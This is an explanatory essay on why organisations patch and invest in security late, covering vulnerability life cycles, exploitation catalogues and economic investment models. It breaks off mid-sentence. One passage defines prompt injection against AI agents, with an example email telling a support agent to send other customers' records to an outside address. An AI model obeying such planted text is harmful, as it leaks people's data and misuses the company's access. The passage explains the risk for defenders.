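# Whether organisations secure their systems only after attacks, and what that means for running AI agents

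## How flaws are found, exploited and fixed

Reactive security means spending money or effort on protecting computer systems in response to an attack, whether on one's own organisation or another. Proactive security means doing so before any such attack. A common complaint about organisations that run shared computer systems is that nearly all their security is reactive, because they leave a known weakness alone until someone publishes a way to exploit it and then rush to respond. Judging this complaint requires knowing how software flaws are found and fixed.

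A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and exploitation is the use of an exploit against real systems. A patch is a change the software's maker supplies to remove the flaw. Users have to apply it themselves unless updates are automatic.

### The life of a vulnerability

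Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, set out a life-cycle model on which later ones build. It has seven states, which usually appear in this order:

1. Birth. Programmers introduce the flaw, usually by accident.
2. Discovery. Someone realises that the flaw matters for security. Outsiders often cannot date this, since the discoverer may never mention it.
3. Disclosure. The discoverer tells others, perhaps the maker alone, perhaps a public mailing list.
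4. Correction. The maker releases a patch or a change of settings that removes the flaw.
5. Publicity. News of the flaw spreads widely, through the press or an official warning.
6. Scripting. Someone turns the attack into a program or recipe that people with little skill can follow.
7. Death. So few systems remain open to attack that the flaw no longer matters, because administrators have patched or retired them or because attackers have lost interest.

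Security researchers now usually split the third state in two, first reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker, who later discloses it to the public, ideally with a patch. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) describes reporting a flaw in React, a widely used software library for building websites, to Meta on 29 November 2025. The React team and the web company Vercel disclosed it and released patches on 3 December, and a working exploit was public about 30 hours later. From then on, each site's safety depended on whether its operators had installed the patch.

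Human specialists long did the work of finding flaws, but AI models now do part of it, and flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed. The AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to find flaws with its Mythos model. Six weeks later, the company had counted more than 23,000 in over 1,000 open-source projects, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. By then, people had confirmed more than 1,500 of the serious ones, and almost 100 had patches.

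The final stage is slow because it happens one machine at a time. Arbaugh and his co-authors followed three flaws through the incident records of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. One was in phf, a small directory program that came with two web servers. Its discoverer published the details in February 1996, and within weeks official warnings explained how to fix it. Someone released an attack script in June. Reported break-ins rose from August and continued until November 1998. All three flaws had patches at least a month before victims reported intrusions. The records include only what victims chose to report, and Arbaugh's team chose the three flaws with the most incidents, so these are not typical. But the records do show that attacks can continue for years after a patch is available.

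### Which steps can change places

In the 2000 model, only birth, discovery and disclosure must come in that order, because each is a cause of the next. Correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any order. CERT/CC's later *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* is more exact, using six events: the maker learns of the flaw, the maker has a fix ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, someone publishes an exploit, and someone observes attacks.

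Six events mark the history of a flaw: the maker learns of it, a fix is ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit is published, and attacks begin. Six events can be ordered in 720 ways, but only 120 are possible here, because the maker has to know of the flaw before preparing a fix, and the fix has to be ready before anyone can deploy it. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) reduces the number to 70 with two simplifying assumptions: the maker learns of a flaw no later than just after the public does, and a published exploit itself informs the public. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* counts orders in which attacks begin before the maker knows of the flaw among the bad ones, and orders in which users have deployed the fix before any attack or public exploit among the very desirable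 ones.

The public may learn of a flaw before a fix is available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) could establish the full order of events for 593 flaws in shared Java libraries. For 17.9% of them, the fixed version came out only after the flaw had appeared in the US national vulnerability database. A maker may also release a fix without mentioning that it concerns security, which gives users no particular reason to hurry. Some steps may never happen. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) found public exploit code for only about 4% of catalogued vulnerabilities. Where the maker runs the software itself, as with most web-based services, it can apply the fix for every customer at once, without waiting for them to hear about it.

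Defenders worry most about flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines these flaws, called zero-days, as vulnerabilities that attackers used maliciously before a patch was publicly available. One of its cases is Oracle E-Business Suite, software that companies use to run their finances and orders. Attackers were exploiting it by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch, so prompt patching could not have kept them out. Executives at many of the customer companies later received extortion emails.

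### Knowing when exploitation began

To fix the most dangerous flaws first, administrators need to know which ones attackers are using. The best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, which is the standard public identifier, there must be reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, and there must be a clear remedy, such as a patch. Failed attempts also count, including those against honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and demonstrations by researchers do not count.

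Other bodies keep similar lists of very different sizes. In September 2026, *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a comparison page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, showed 1,713 entries for CISA, 2,886 for a catalogue named Previdian and 50 for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A flaw missing from one list may still be under attack.

In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which legally requires US federal agencies to set patching priorities by KEV status and three other factors: whether the public can reach the system, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that agencies must fix the most dangerous combinations within three days and check for intruders who are already inside. Some low-risk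 flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. The deadlines become binding in every case from about 7 December 2026. Patching in response to attacks is therefore partly official policy, and not only a habit of careless administrators.

Time to exploit is the interval from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, and it is negative if exploitation came first. The date of the first attack is rarely public. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,756 flaws with a recorded exploitation date. For 2,401 of them, that date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and only 875 dates came from a first detection by a honeypot or similar sensor. CISA entered 287 flaws on the day its catalogue opened in November 2021, and attacks on many of those must have started earlier. Treating a listing date as the date of the first attack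 therefore tends to make attackers look slower than they were.

### Two delays

Patch lag is the time between a patch becoming available and an organisation applying it. Investment lag is the time between a risk becoming known and an organisation paying for protection against it. An organisation can have a short lag of one kind and a long lag of the other, though people often confuse the two. A hospital might install every patch within a week but go years without a second login check for staff who work from home, even though it knows that criminals steal passwords. A bank might spend generously on monitoring but leave an old payments server unpatched for months because staff are afraid to restart it.

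The disputed claim can mean that administrators leave available patches uninstalled until an exploit is public, or that organisations do not buy protection until an attack has hurt them or a neighbour. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other, since a record of patch dates does not show budgets. The two delays are still connected, because money spent on automatic updates, or on a reliable list of the organisation's machines, shortens patch lag later. Only earlier investment can help at first against a zero-day, because there is no patch to apply. For instance, attackers would find it harder to reach a vulnerable system that the organisation had already kept off the public internet.

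### Why shared systems matter

An unpatched home computer mostly endangers its owner, but an administrator's delay in patching a shared server, network or platform exposes everyone who uses it. Markovic (2026) reported in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* that a suspected China-linked espionage group had been attacking vCenter, a console administrators use to manage large numbers of virtual machines. Whoever controls the console may reach every system it manages, including those of departments or customers who don't know the console exists.

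A flaw in shared code can put many projects at risk. Hasan and colleagues started from 832 flaws in Java libraries and found 44,450 pairings of a flaw with a project that depended on the affected code. A tenth of the flaws accounted for 72.1% of the pairings. Users of those projects must wait for the library's maintainers to release a fix and then for the project to adopt it, and they control neither delay.

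An administrator who postpones a fix saves time and avoids an interruption, but if an attack comes, much of the loss falls on customers, patients or other companies. Economists call a loss that falls on others an externality. Because of it, a delay can be reasonable for the administrator and still be bad overall.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an organisation has 100 machines with the same flaw, and the maker releases a patch on day 0. Attackers begin exploiting the flaw on day 20, when 60 machines are still unpatched. The number of unpatched machines then falls evenly to 20 by day 60.

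| Day | Machines still open | Share unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 20 (exploitation starts) | 60 | 60% |
| 30 | 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 20 | 20% |

Between day 20 and day 60, the number of unpatched machines falls from 60 to 20, an average of 40. Over 40 days, that makes 40 × 40 = 1,600 machine-days of exposure to live attack. If exploitation had started on day 0, and the number of unpatched machines had fallen evenly from 100 to 60 over the first 20 days, there would have been another 80 × 20 = 1,600 machine-days. The exposure would have doubled even if the organisation patched at the same speed.

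The last column of the table traces a survival curve, a graph of the share of machines still unfixed over time. The name comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive. A curve describes patching better than a single date does because, as CERT/CC notes of its own model, fixes are deployed gradually across many machines, each with its own state. In the example, exposure to attack is the area under the curve from day 20 onwards, multiplied by 100 machines.

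Reports on patching often give only the median, the time by which half the machines have the fix, which here is day 30. But 1,050 of the 1,600 machine-days of exposure come after day 30, from the slower half. If the last 20 machines also stay open until day 180, perhaps because nobody remembers them, they add 20 × 120 = 2,400 machine-days. That is more than all the exposure up to day 60, yet the median is still day 30. An attacker needs only one open machine to get in, so the slowest machines may matter more than the typical one. Figures on attackers have the same problem. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a measurement of the time until exploit code became public in which the median was 2 days and the mean was 91.

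### AI agents and the three views

Organisations are now connecting AI agents to their shared systems. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it read data and take actions on computer systems. For example, an agent might read a company's support inbox, look up each customer's order and issue refunds.

In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material an AI model reads to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. For example, a customer's email to an inbox the agent handles could contain a line telling it to send other customers' records to an outside address. If the agent follows that instruction, the sender has used the company's access to the records without breaking into any system.

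Three explanations for why organisations so often protect their systems late can be tested, first for ordinary software and then for agents. The first is that poor habits and incentives lead the people who decide on security to put it off, since they seldom bear all the harm from an attack and get little credit for preventing one. The second is that waiting is often a sensible way to use limited money, because attackers never exploit most flaws and evidence of exploitation shows where spending will help. The third is that organisations lack capacity, and many would fix far more flaws if they had the staff, the tools and the freedom to take systems offline.

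## The view that organisations wait until they are harmed

People have blamed late security on bad habits and incentives for more than fifty years. During the 1960s computer makers introduced time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The US Air Force wanted to put secret and unclassified work on the same machine, for users with different security clearances. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no system on sale could do this safely. Makers had designed their systems to contain accidents, assuming that no user would attack deliberately. The Air Force instead bought separate computers, ran secret jobs at night and cleared every user to the highest level of secrecy. The panel estimated that these precautions cost about $100 million a year.

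### Penetrate and patch

The usual way to check a system was to have specialists, known as a tiger team, break into it, and then to repair the holes they had used. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) calls this "penetrate and patch" and describes the work as mostly unending. Anderson's panel thought the method futile for keeping apart users with different clearances. After one successful break-in, programmers and testers spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a large system, but a second break-in took less than one person-week. The panel also argued that a team's failure to break in proves little, because the team may have missed the flaw.

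The panel estimated how much each way of securing a system would cost its owner and how much an attacker would then have to spend to break in.

| Approach | Cost to the owner, per system | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuild selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign from the start | $10 million | Attack blocked |

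On these figures, an owner who repairs the known flaws spends $500,000 to add $5,000 to the attacker's costs.

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives a statistical reason why patching does so little. Suppose a large product has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as many hours.) The argument assumes that different testers find different bugs. If they tend to find the same ones, the defender is much more likely to have found the attacker's bug.

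The 1972 panel wanted the Air Force to pay for a new design instead. Whenever a program tried to reach data, a device or another program, a component called a reference monitor would check the attempt against a list of the user's permissions. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel called its software part a security kernel. Honeywell's GCOS III, a system then in use, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check that thoroughly, and most of it ran with the memory limits switched off. The panel priced a secure prototype at $8 million over six years.

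The panel was worried about investment lag, whereas the modern complaint is about slow patching. The panel thought that shortening patch lag would barely help. An administrator who installed every fix on the day it came out would still have been doing what the panel called futile.

### Why buyers did not ask for secure systems

Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, was the most secure operating system on the market in the early 1970s. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back on the security evaluation of Multics they published in 1974 as Air Force officers. The Air Force had proposed a project to improve the system's security, but Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. The two officers set out to find evidence that it was not. They broke in, and they also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, in the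 development system at MIT. Honeywell unknowingly shipped the trap door to the Pentagon, and nobody noticed it until about a year after the evaluation came out.

Honeywell then built the improvements and gave them to every Multics customer. It had rejected an argument and then responded to a demonstrated attack, which is just what the critics complain about. The larger plan, to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, ended in August 1976, when the Air Force ordered all its computer security work to stop.

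The US Department of Defense tried to create a market for secure systems. In 1983 it published the Orange Book, a set of criteria that graded systems from D up to A1. To earn an A1, a maker had to show mathematically that the design met a formal definition of security. Officials expected makers to start with the lower grades and work upwards as demand grew. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015).

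MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a vicious circle. Building a highly secure system and getting it graded took years, so it was expensive and already dated when it went on sale. Government buyers would ask for strong security, then waive the requirement and choose something cheaper and newer. Low sales pushed up the cost of each copy. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP. The computer maker DEC took a secure kernel from a feasibility study in 1982 to customer trials in late 1989, then dropped it as unprofitable. Steven Lipner, the manager who cancelled it, had sat on the 1972 panel.

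Complacency does not explain all of this. DEC's kernel could not connect to Ethernet networks, and export controls would have lost it foreign customers. In a Navy experiment, a secure message system proved almost unusable. Lipner adds that when independent researchers began looking for flaws in the late 1990s, products that had passed official evaluation did no better than others. Few products had earned the top grades, so this is weak evidence about security kernels, but it gave buyers a reason to doubt the evaluations. Makers told Karger and Schell's generation that customers would not pay for high security, while customers said nobody had offered it in a mainstream product.

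### Costs that fall on others

Ross Anderson's explanation is that the party able to protect a system is often not the one that suffers when it fails. His main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there could therefore refuse most claims and had little reason to look for weaknesses. They grew careless, which led to an epidemic of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Banks in the four countries surely differed in other ways too, but low security spending cannot explain why the European banks did worse.

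The same reasoning applies to anyone whose computer can be used to harm strangers. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson repeats a remark by the economist Hal Varian that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer but probably wouldn't spend $1 to stop it being used against Amazon.

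Software makers also have a commercial reason to put security off. Where the first product to gain many users tends to win, a maker that delays its launch to fix flaws may lose the market. Anderson calls it "perfectly rational" for such a company to ship early and fix the product in later versions.

### Successful prevention is invisible

Even an organisation that would bear the whole loss from a break-in may spend too little on security. Suppose a security manager buys a new protection and no break-in follows. The protection may have stopped ten attacks, or nobody may have tried. The finance director can't tell which, and sees only the bill. At the next budget, a sales team that can point to new customers has a stronger case, so it gets the money.

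In *Information Security Investments*, Weishäupl, Yasasin and Schryen of the University of Regensburg in Germany found that firms reasoned in much this way. In February 2016 they interviewed managers and consultants at 12 European firms, seven of which advised others on security, for about 90 minutes each. One consultant said that firms know what they spend on security but not "how many attacks and how much loss are prevented". Another said that a chief executive who may soon be replaced has more to gain from this year's profit than from a long-term investment. The drawbacks of security, meanwhile, were easy to see, because staff complained about long passwords and slower work.

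None of the firms used academics' formulas for calculating the return on security spending. They relied mostly on risk analyses or gut feeling. Their learning was ad hoc, and the researchers concluded that incidents always triggered it. Firms rarely checked whether the security technology they had already installed was still suitable. One consultant called investment decisions "always event-driven".

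The study covered twelve firms, too few to show that organisations always wait until they are harmed, and most of the people interviewed made their living by advising companies to take security more seriously. Its findings also don't fully fit the critics' view, because the main reasons for spending were laws, industry rules and the demands of business partners. Only a few firms acted out of fear after recent incidents. Many seem to have waited until someone compelled them to act, and a law can do that before any attack happens.

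### How a missed deadline becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of trouble with its O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and tried to fix the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA came to regard the seals as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Each review judged the latest damage against what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped a little every time without anyone deciding to lower it.

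Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that conduct which looks plainly wrong from outside "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". The process does not require recklessness. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that each decision made sense to the people taking it. Every mission produced anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so a worn seal did not stand out as a warning.

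This could easily happen with patches. A team might have a rule that urgent fixes must be installed within 14 days. One month it is busy and takes 25 days, and nothing bad happens. The next time, 25 days seems tolerable and 40 only a little worse. A year later the team works to a limit of about two months, though the written limit is still 14 days, and a new recruit who objects seems fussy. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has since applied Vaughan's idea to AI systems.

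NASA's engineers had the damaged seals to examine, but an administrator who leaves a server unpatched may have no such evidence. A year with no sign of an attack could mean that nobody attacked or that an intruder got in unnoticed.

### Low spending that hides its own effects

An organisation that spends little on monitoring its systems will notice few intrusions, and its managers may take the low count as proof that they are spending enough. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, a 2010 simulation study, explored this loop with system dynamics, a method for modelling how causes feed back on one another over time. It considered three rules that organisations use, which are to invest in their ability to respond to incidents when the number of incidents rises, when their severity reaches a set level, or when their cost does. Under all three rules, the organisation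 starts building its defences only after the trouble has begun. In the simulations, managers also became trapped, unable to see the risk. Investing in advance reduced the severity of incidents.

If an organisation waits to record a set number of attacks before improving its security, weaker monitoring means it suffers more attacks before it acts. Suppose a company will pay for better security once it records ten intrusions in a year. It has 40, but its monitoring catches only one in ten, so it records four and spends nothing. It would take 100 intrusions for the company to act. If its monitoring caught half of them, it would act after 20.

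A simulation can show that, under certain assumptions, organisations wait until they are harmed, but it can't show how many actually do. Some evidence suggests that the conditions for waiting are common. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Only 32% of the businesses had used security monitoring tools in the past year. Among medium-sized businesses, 16% updated senior managers on security whenever there was a breach or attack, instead of on a regular schedule.

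### Whether "culture" explains too much

Critics like to cite the same survey's finding that only 34% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, although 72% called cyber security a high priority for their senior managers. The figure for charities was 20%. The business figure was 32% in the previous edition, and the survey team did not list this policy among the controls that had become significantly more common. Interviewees often said that news of large attacks had prompted discussion at work, yet the share of businesses that had trained staff in the past year stayed at 19%. About a quarter of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI had practices for managing its security risks.

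These figures are weak evidence of a bad security culture, because almost any figures would fit that idea. If the only evidence of a firm's bad culture is that it patches late, culture does not explain the late patching. A small business whose computers update themselves may have no written policy and not need one. Medium and large businesses in the survey were also more likely than average to have every protection it asked about. 90% of large businesses required a second login check, against 47% of all businesses. That pattern fits the view that organisations lack capacity at least as well as it fits the view that they have a bad culture. One small health and social care business told interviewers that it could not simply find "18 grand" for new computers.

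The critics' view is testable only if it predicts something that the other two do not. A good test is a firm with money and skilled staff that knows about a serious flaw and has a cheap, reliable fix that would interrupt nothing. If organisations wait because they are using limited money sensibly, this firm should act at once, since the fix costs less than the risk. It should also act at once if organisations wait because they lack capacity, since it has plenty. Only the critics expect it to wait until an attack hurts it or a neighbour.

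Their explanations also imply different remedies. If firms delay because others bear the losses, making the firms liable should speed them up without a bigger budget, and the cash machine example suggests that it can. If poor monitoring hides the damage, better monitoring should increase spending even when attacks have not increased. The UK survey can't be used to test either prediction or to identify firms that ignored an easy fix. Eric Rescorla's study of servers whose operators had a free patch available comes closer to identifying them.

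## The view that waiting for evidence of attack is often sensible

An organisation that leaves a weakness unfixed until someone attacks may have judged the risk correctly. Money spent guarding against an attack that never comes cannot be recovered, and no organisation can afford to guard against everything. In several models of this choice by economists and computer scientists, a careful manager would do much of what critics call negligent.

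### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model has four quantities:

- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra.
- L is the damage a breach would do to the firm, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.
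- z is the firm's extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z.

Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is (v − S(z, v))L − z. The firm should keep spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

To get an answer, the model needs a formula for S. One that Gordon and Loeb use is S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effective the spending is. If α is 0.00001 per dollar and β is 1, the first $100,000 halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and halving it again takes another $200,000. The best amount to spend is then

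z = ((vαβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/α

provided that vαβL, which is the saving from the first dollar, is more than 1. Otherwise the firm should spend nothing. With L at $1 million, the results are as follows.

| Believed v | Expected loss with no spending | Saving from the first dollar | Best spending | Chance an attack then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $50,000 | $0.50 | $0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $1.00 | $0 | 10% |
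| 0.2 | $200,000 | $2.00 | $41,421 | 14% |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $5.00 | $123,607 | 22% |

A single breach can move a firm from the top row to the bottom one. Suppose its managers think there is a 90% chance that their system is sound, meaning no attack can succeed, and a 10% chance that it is weak, meaning half of all attacks succeed. These beliefs make v 0.05, and the firm rightly spends nothing. After a breach, the managers know the system is weak, so v rises to 0.5 and the firm rightly spends about $124,000. Someone who saw only its budgets would conclude that it had ignored security until it was breached. Even after this spending, 22% of attacks would succeed, so a second breach would not prove that the firm had spent too little.

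The model covers a single period and includes no learning, so the change of belief is an addition to it. Under the same figures, waiting can also be a mistake. If the system is weak, spending $123,607 cuts the expected loss by $276,393, a net gain of $152,786. There is a one in ten chance that the system is weak, so a test that could reliably tell a weak system from a sound one would be worth a tenth of that gain, or about $15,000. Real tests are less reliable and so worth less, but a firm that could buy a good one for $5,000 would do better to buy it than to wait for a breach.

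### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss, for two families of formula. One is the formula above, for which the limit falls to 25% when β is 1. The other is S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), which makes very weak systems extremely expensive to protect. Under this second formula, with α at 0.00001 and L at $400,000, a firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7.

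The proof depends on several assumptions. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. It faces one threat, whose probability it cannot change, and the possible loss is not catastrophic. Information that nobody can breach stays safe without spending, and a firm that spends nothing leaves v unchanged. Each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and enough spending can bring that chance as close to zero as the firm likes. The firm already has some security in place, so it pays no fixed cost to add more.

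The best amount to spend can exceed the 37% limit even under these assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built formulas that satisfy them but make it best to spend almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition, on how smoothly the benefits of spending diminish, raises the figure to nearly 100%. Willemson started from threats that a firm can remove completely if it pays enough, which makes it worth paying more. Nobody has shown that any of these formulas describes a real company.

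Other researchers have changed the original model's assumptions about attackers and time. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) replaces the fixed threat with a rational attacker. It finds that the original model then gives too low a spending level for a broad range of systems, and that the best amount to spend may be as much as the whole potential loss. By contrast, *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that the prospect of a shift in technology can lower the best amount to spend now.

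Even without the 37% limit, waiting can be sensible if the first dollar spent on security saves less than a dollar, which can happen with Willemson's formulas too. Fixed costs make this more likely, because a security product with a high minimum price has to prevent a larger loss to be worth buying.

### Letting attackers reveal the weakest point

A firm with many possible weaknesses must also decide which to protect. In 2009 Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore published a model of this problem called the iterated weakest link. A defender faces several possible attacks and can pay to block each one, but is unsure how much each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows these costs and in every round carries out the cheapest unblocked attack, if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack the attacker used and can block it before the next round. Each successful attack takes only part of what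 the defender owns.

Suppose attackers could get into a firm's systems by five routes, and blocking each costs the firm $10,000 a year. Only two are cheap enough for attackers to use, but the firm doesn't know which two. Attackers try once a year, and a successful attack costs the firm $25,000. Blocking all five routes from the start costs $250,000 over five years. If the firm waits, it loses $25,000 in the first year. In the second year, it pays $10,000 to block the route attackers used and loses another $25,000 to an attack through the other cheap route. For the remaining three years, it pays $20,000 a year to block both, and no attack succeeds. Waiting costs $120,000 in total, less than half the cost of blocking everything.

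British banks took a similar approach to payment card fraud, blocking one route and then seeing where criminals went before blocking the next. After banks introduced chips to verify cards in shops and at cash machines, criminals used cloned cards at foreign machines that did not check the chip, and fraud on purchases made without the physical card rose much more than forecast. Many banks then gave customers card readers for online transactions.

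Waiting makes sense in this model because the defender is uncertain about which routes matter. A firm that knew which two mattered would block them on the first day and spend only $100,000. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to include secure engineering done before a system goes into use. This engineering reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive, so the defender gains less from waiting.

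The cost of adding protection later also matters. If each late addition meant rebuilding part of the system for more than $65,000 extra, the firm in the example would do better to block all five routes at the start.

### Moving a fixed budget towards the attacks

Many security managers cannot increase their budget after an attack, but they can reallocate it. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) modelled a system as a map of the steps an attacker can take, for example from the internet to a web server and from there to a customer database. The attacker gains something at each point reached. Spending on a step's defence makes that step more expensive for the attacker, but the same amount of money has less effect where there is more to defend. In each round, the defender divides the budget, then the attacker sees the division and picks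 a route. The defender then learns which steps the attacker used.

The defender starts out knowing nothing about the system. After each attack, it multiplies the weight of every step the attacker used, then divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose each attack doubles a step's weight. If attackers have used step A twice and step B once, the weights are 4 and 2, and A gets two-thirds of the budget. An attack through C, a step the defender had not known about, gives C a weight of 2. The budget is then split 50% to A and 25% each to B and C, so the defender responds to the new attack while still funding the old defences. In the full version, the multiplier shrinks as the defender gains experience, and steps that are easier to defend gain weight faster.

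Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches the profit against the best fixed plan, even if someone who knew the whole system drew up that plan in advance. After T attacks on a system with N steps, all equally easy to defend, the attacker's average extra profit is at most

B√(ln N/2T) + B(ln N + 1)/T

where B is the budget. For a system with 20 steps, this limit is 79% of the budget after 10 attacks, 16% after 100 and 4% after 1,000. A bank that deals with card fraud every day would soon benefit from the result, but an organisation that suffers two serious break-ins in a decade gets almost no guarantee from it.

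Reacting can also beat planning when the planner guesses wrong. Suppose a company has ten databases that look equally valuable, but only one holds anything worth stealing. A planner who can't tell which one it is will give each database a tenth of the budget, and the attacker's return will be ten times what it would have been if the planner had known. A defender who reacts to attacks learns from them which database to protect.

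The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move money without penalty, and that the defender sees the route of every attack. It also assumes that protection rises in proportion to spending. As Barth's team acknowledges, the model therefore fits individual patches poorly, because a patch removes a flaw only once it is complete.

### How few flaws attackers use

A manager who waits for evidence of attack assumes that most flaws will never matter, and measurements support that assumption. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports signs of exploitation for only about 6% of all published vulnerabilities. Exploitation reached more than a tenth of organisations for fewer than 5% of those, or less than 0.3% of all published vulnerabilities. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, cites a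 study that put the exploited share at 5%. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a figure of 2.6% for 2019 and predicts that the share will fall as people find more flaws that nobody bothers to exploit.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit depends on what counts as evidence. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found public evidence of exploitation for fewer than 4,000 flaws in total. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, about 5% of the roughly 239,000 with a severity score. Either way, an organisation that patched flaws in random order would spend most of its effort on ones that attackers ignore. But even a 1% risk of attack can justify a patch that takes almost no effort to apply.

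Organisations can also try to predict which flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes daily estimates of the probability that someone will exploit each known flaw within 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, began publishing version 5 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and perfect prediction gets 1.

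Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS version 4 for a hypothetical team that could examine only 5% of new flaws, chosen 30 days after publication. Of 38,368 eligible flaws published between mid-March and the end of December 2025, 40 entered CISA's KEV catalogue during the following 180 days. Choosing 1,919 flaws by EPSS ranking caught 16 of the 40. Choosing the same number by CVSS, the standard severity score, caught 5, and picking at random would have caught about 2. In the first quarter of 2026, only 11 eligible flaws entered the catalogue. EPSS caught 3 and CVSS caught 4, too few to show which method was better.

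Prediction is therefore much better than chance, but it misses many exploited flaws and may miss the most urgent ones. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that 42% of the vulnerabilities exploited within a day had EPSS scores below 10%. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data, another 92 flaws had entered the KEV catalogue before the 30 days were up, more than twice as many as entered in the next 180. A team that checked for evidence once a month could be weeks late for most of the exploited flaws.

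Organisations also cannot safely forget a flaw just because attackers have not exploited it recently. Cyentia found that half of the flaws that are eventually exploited are first attacked more than 139 days after publication, and that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published over ten years ago.

### Patches that break things

A patch can itself take a system down. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared this risk with the risk of a break-in. On their account, an administrator should install a patch at the earliest time when

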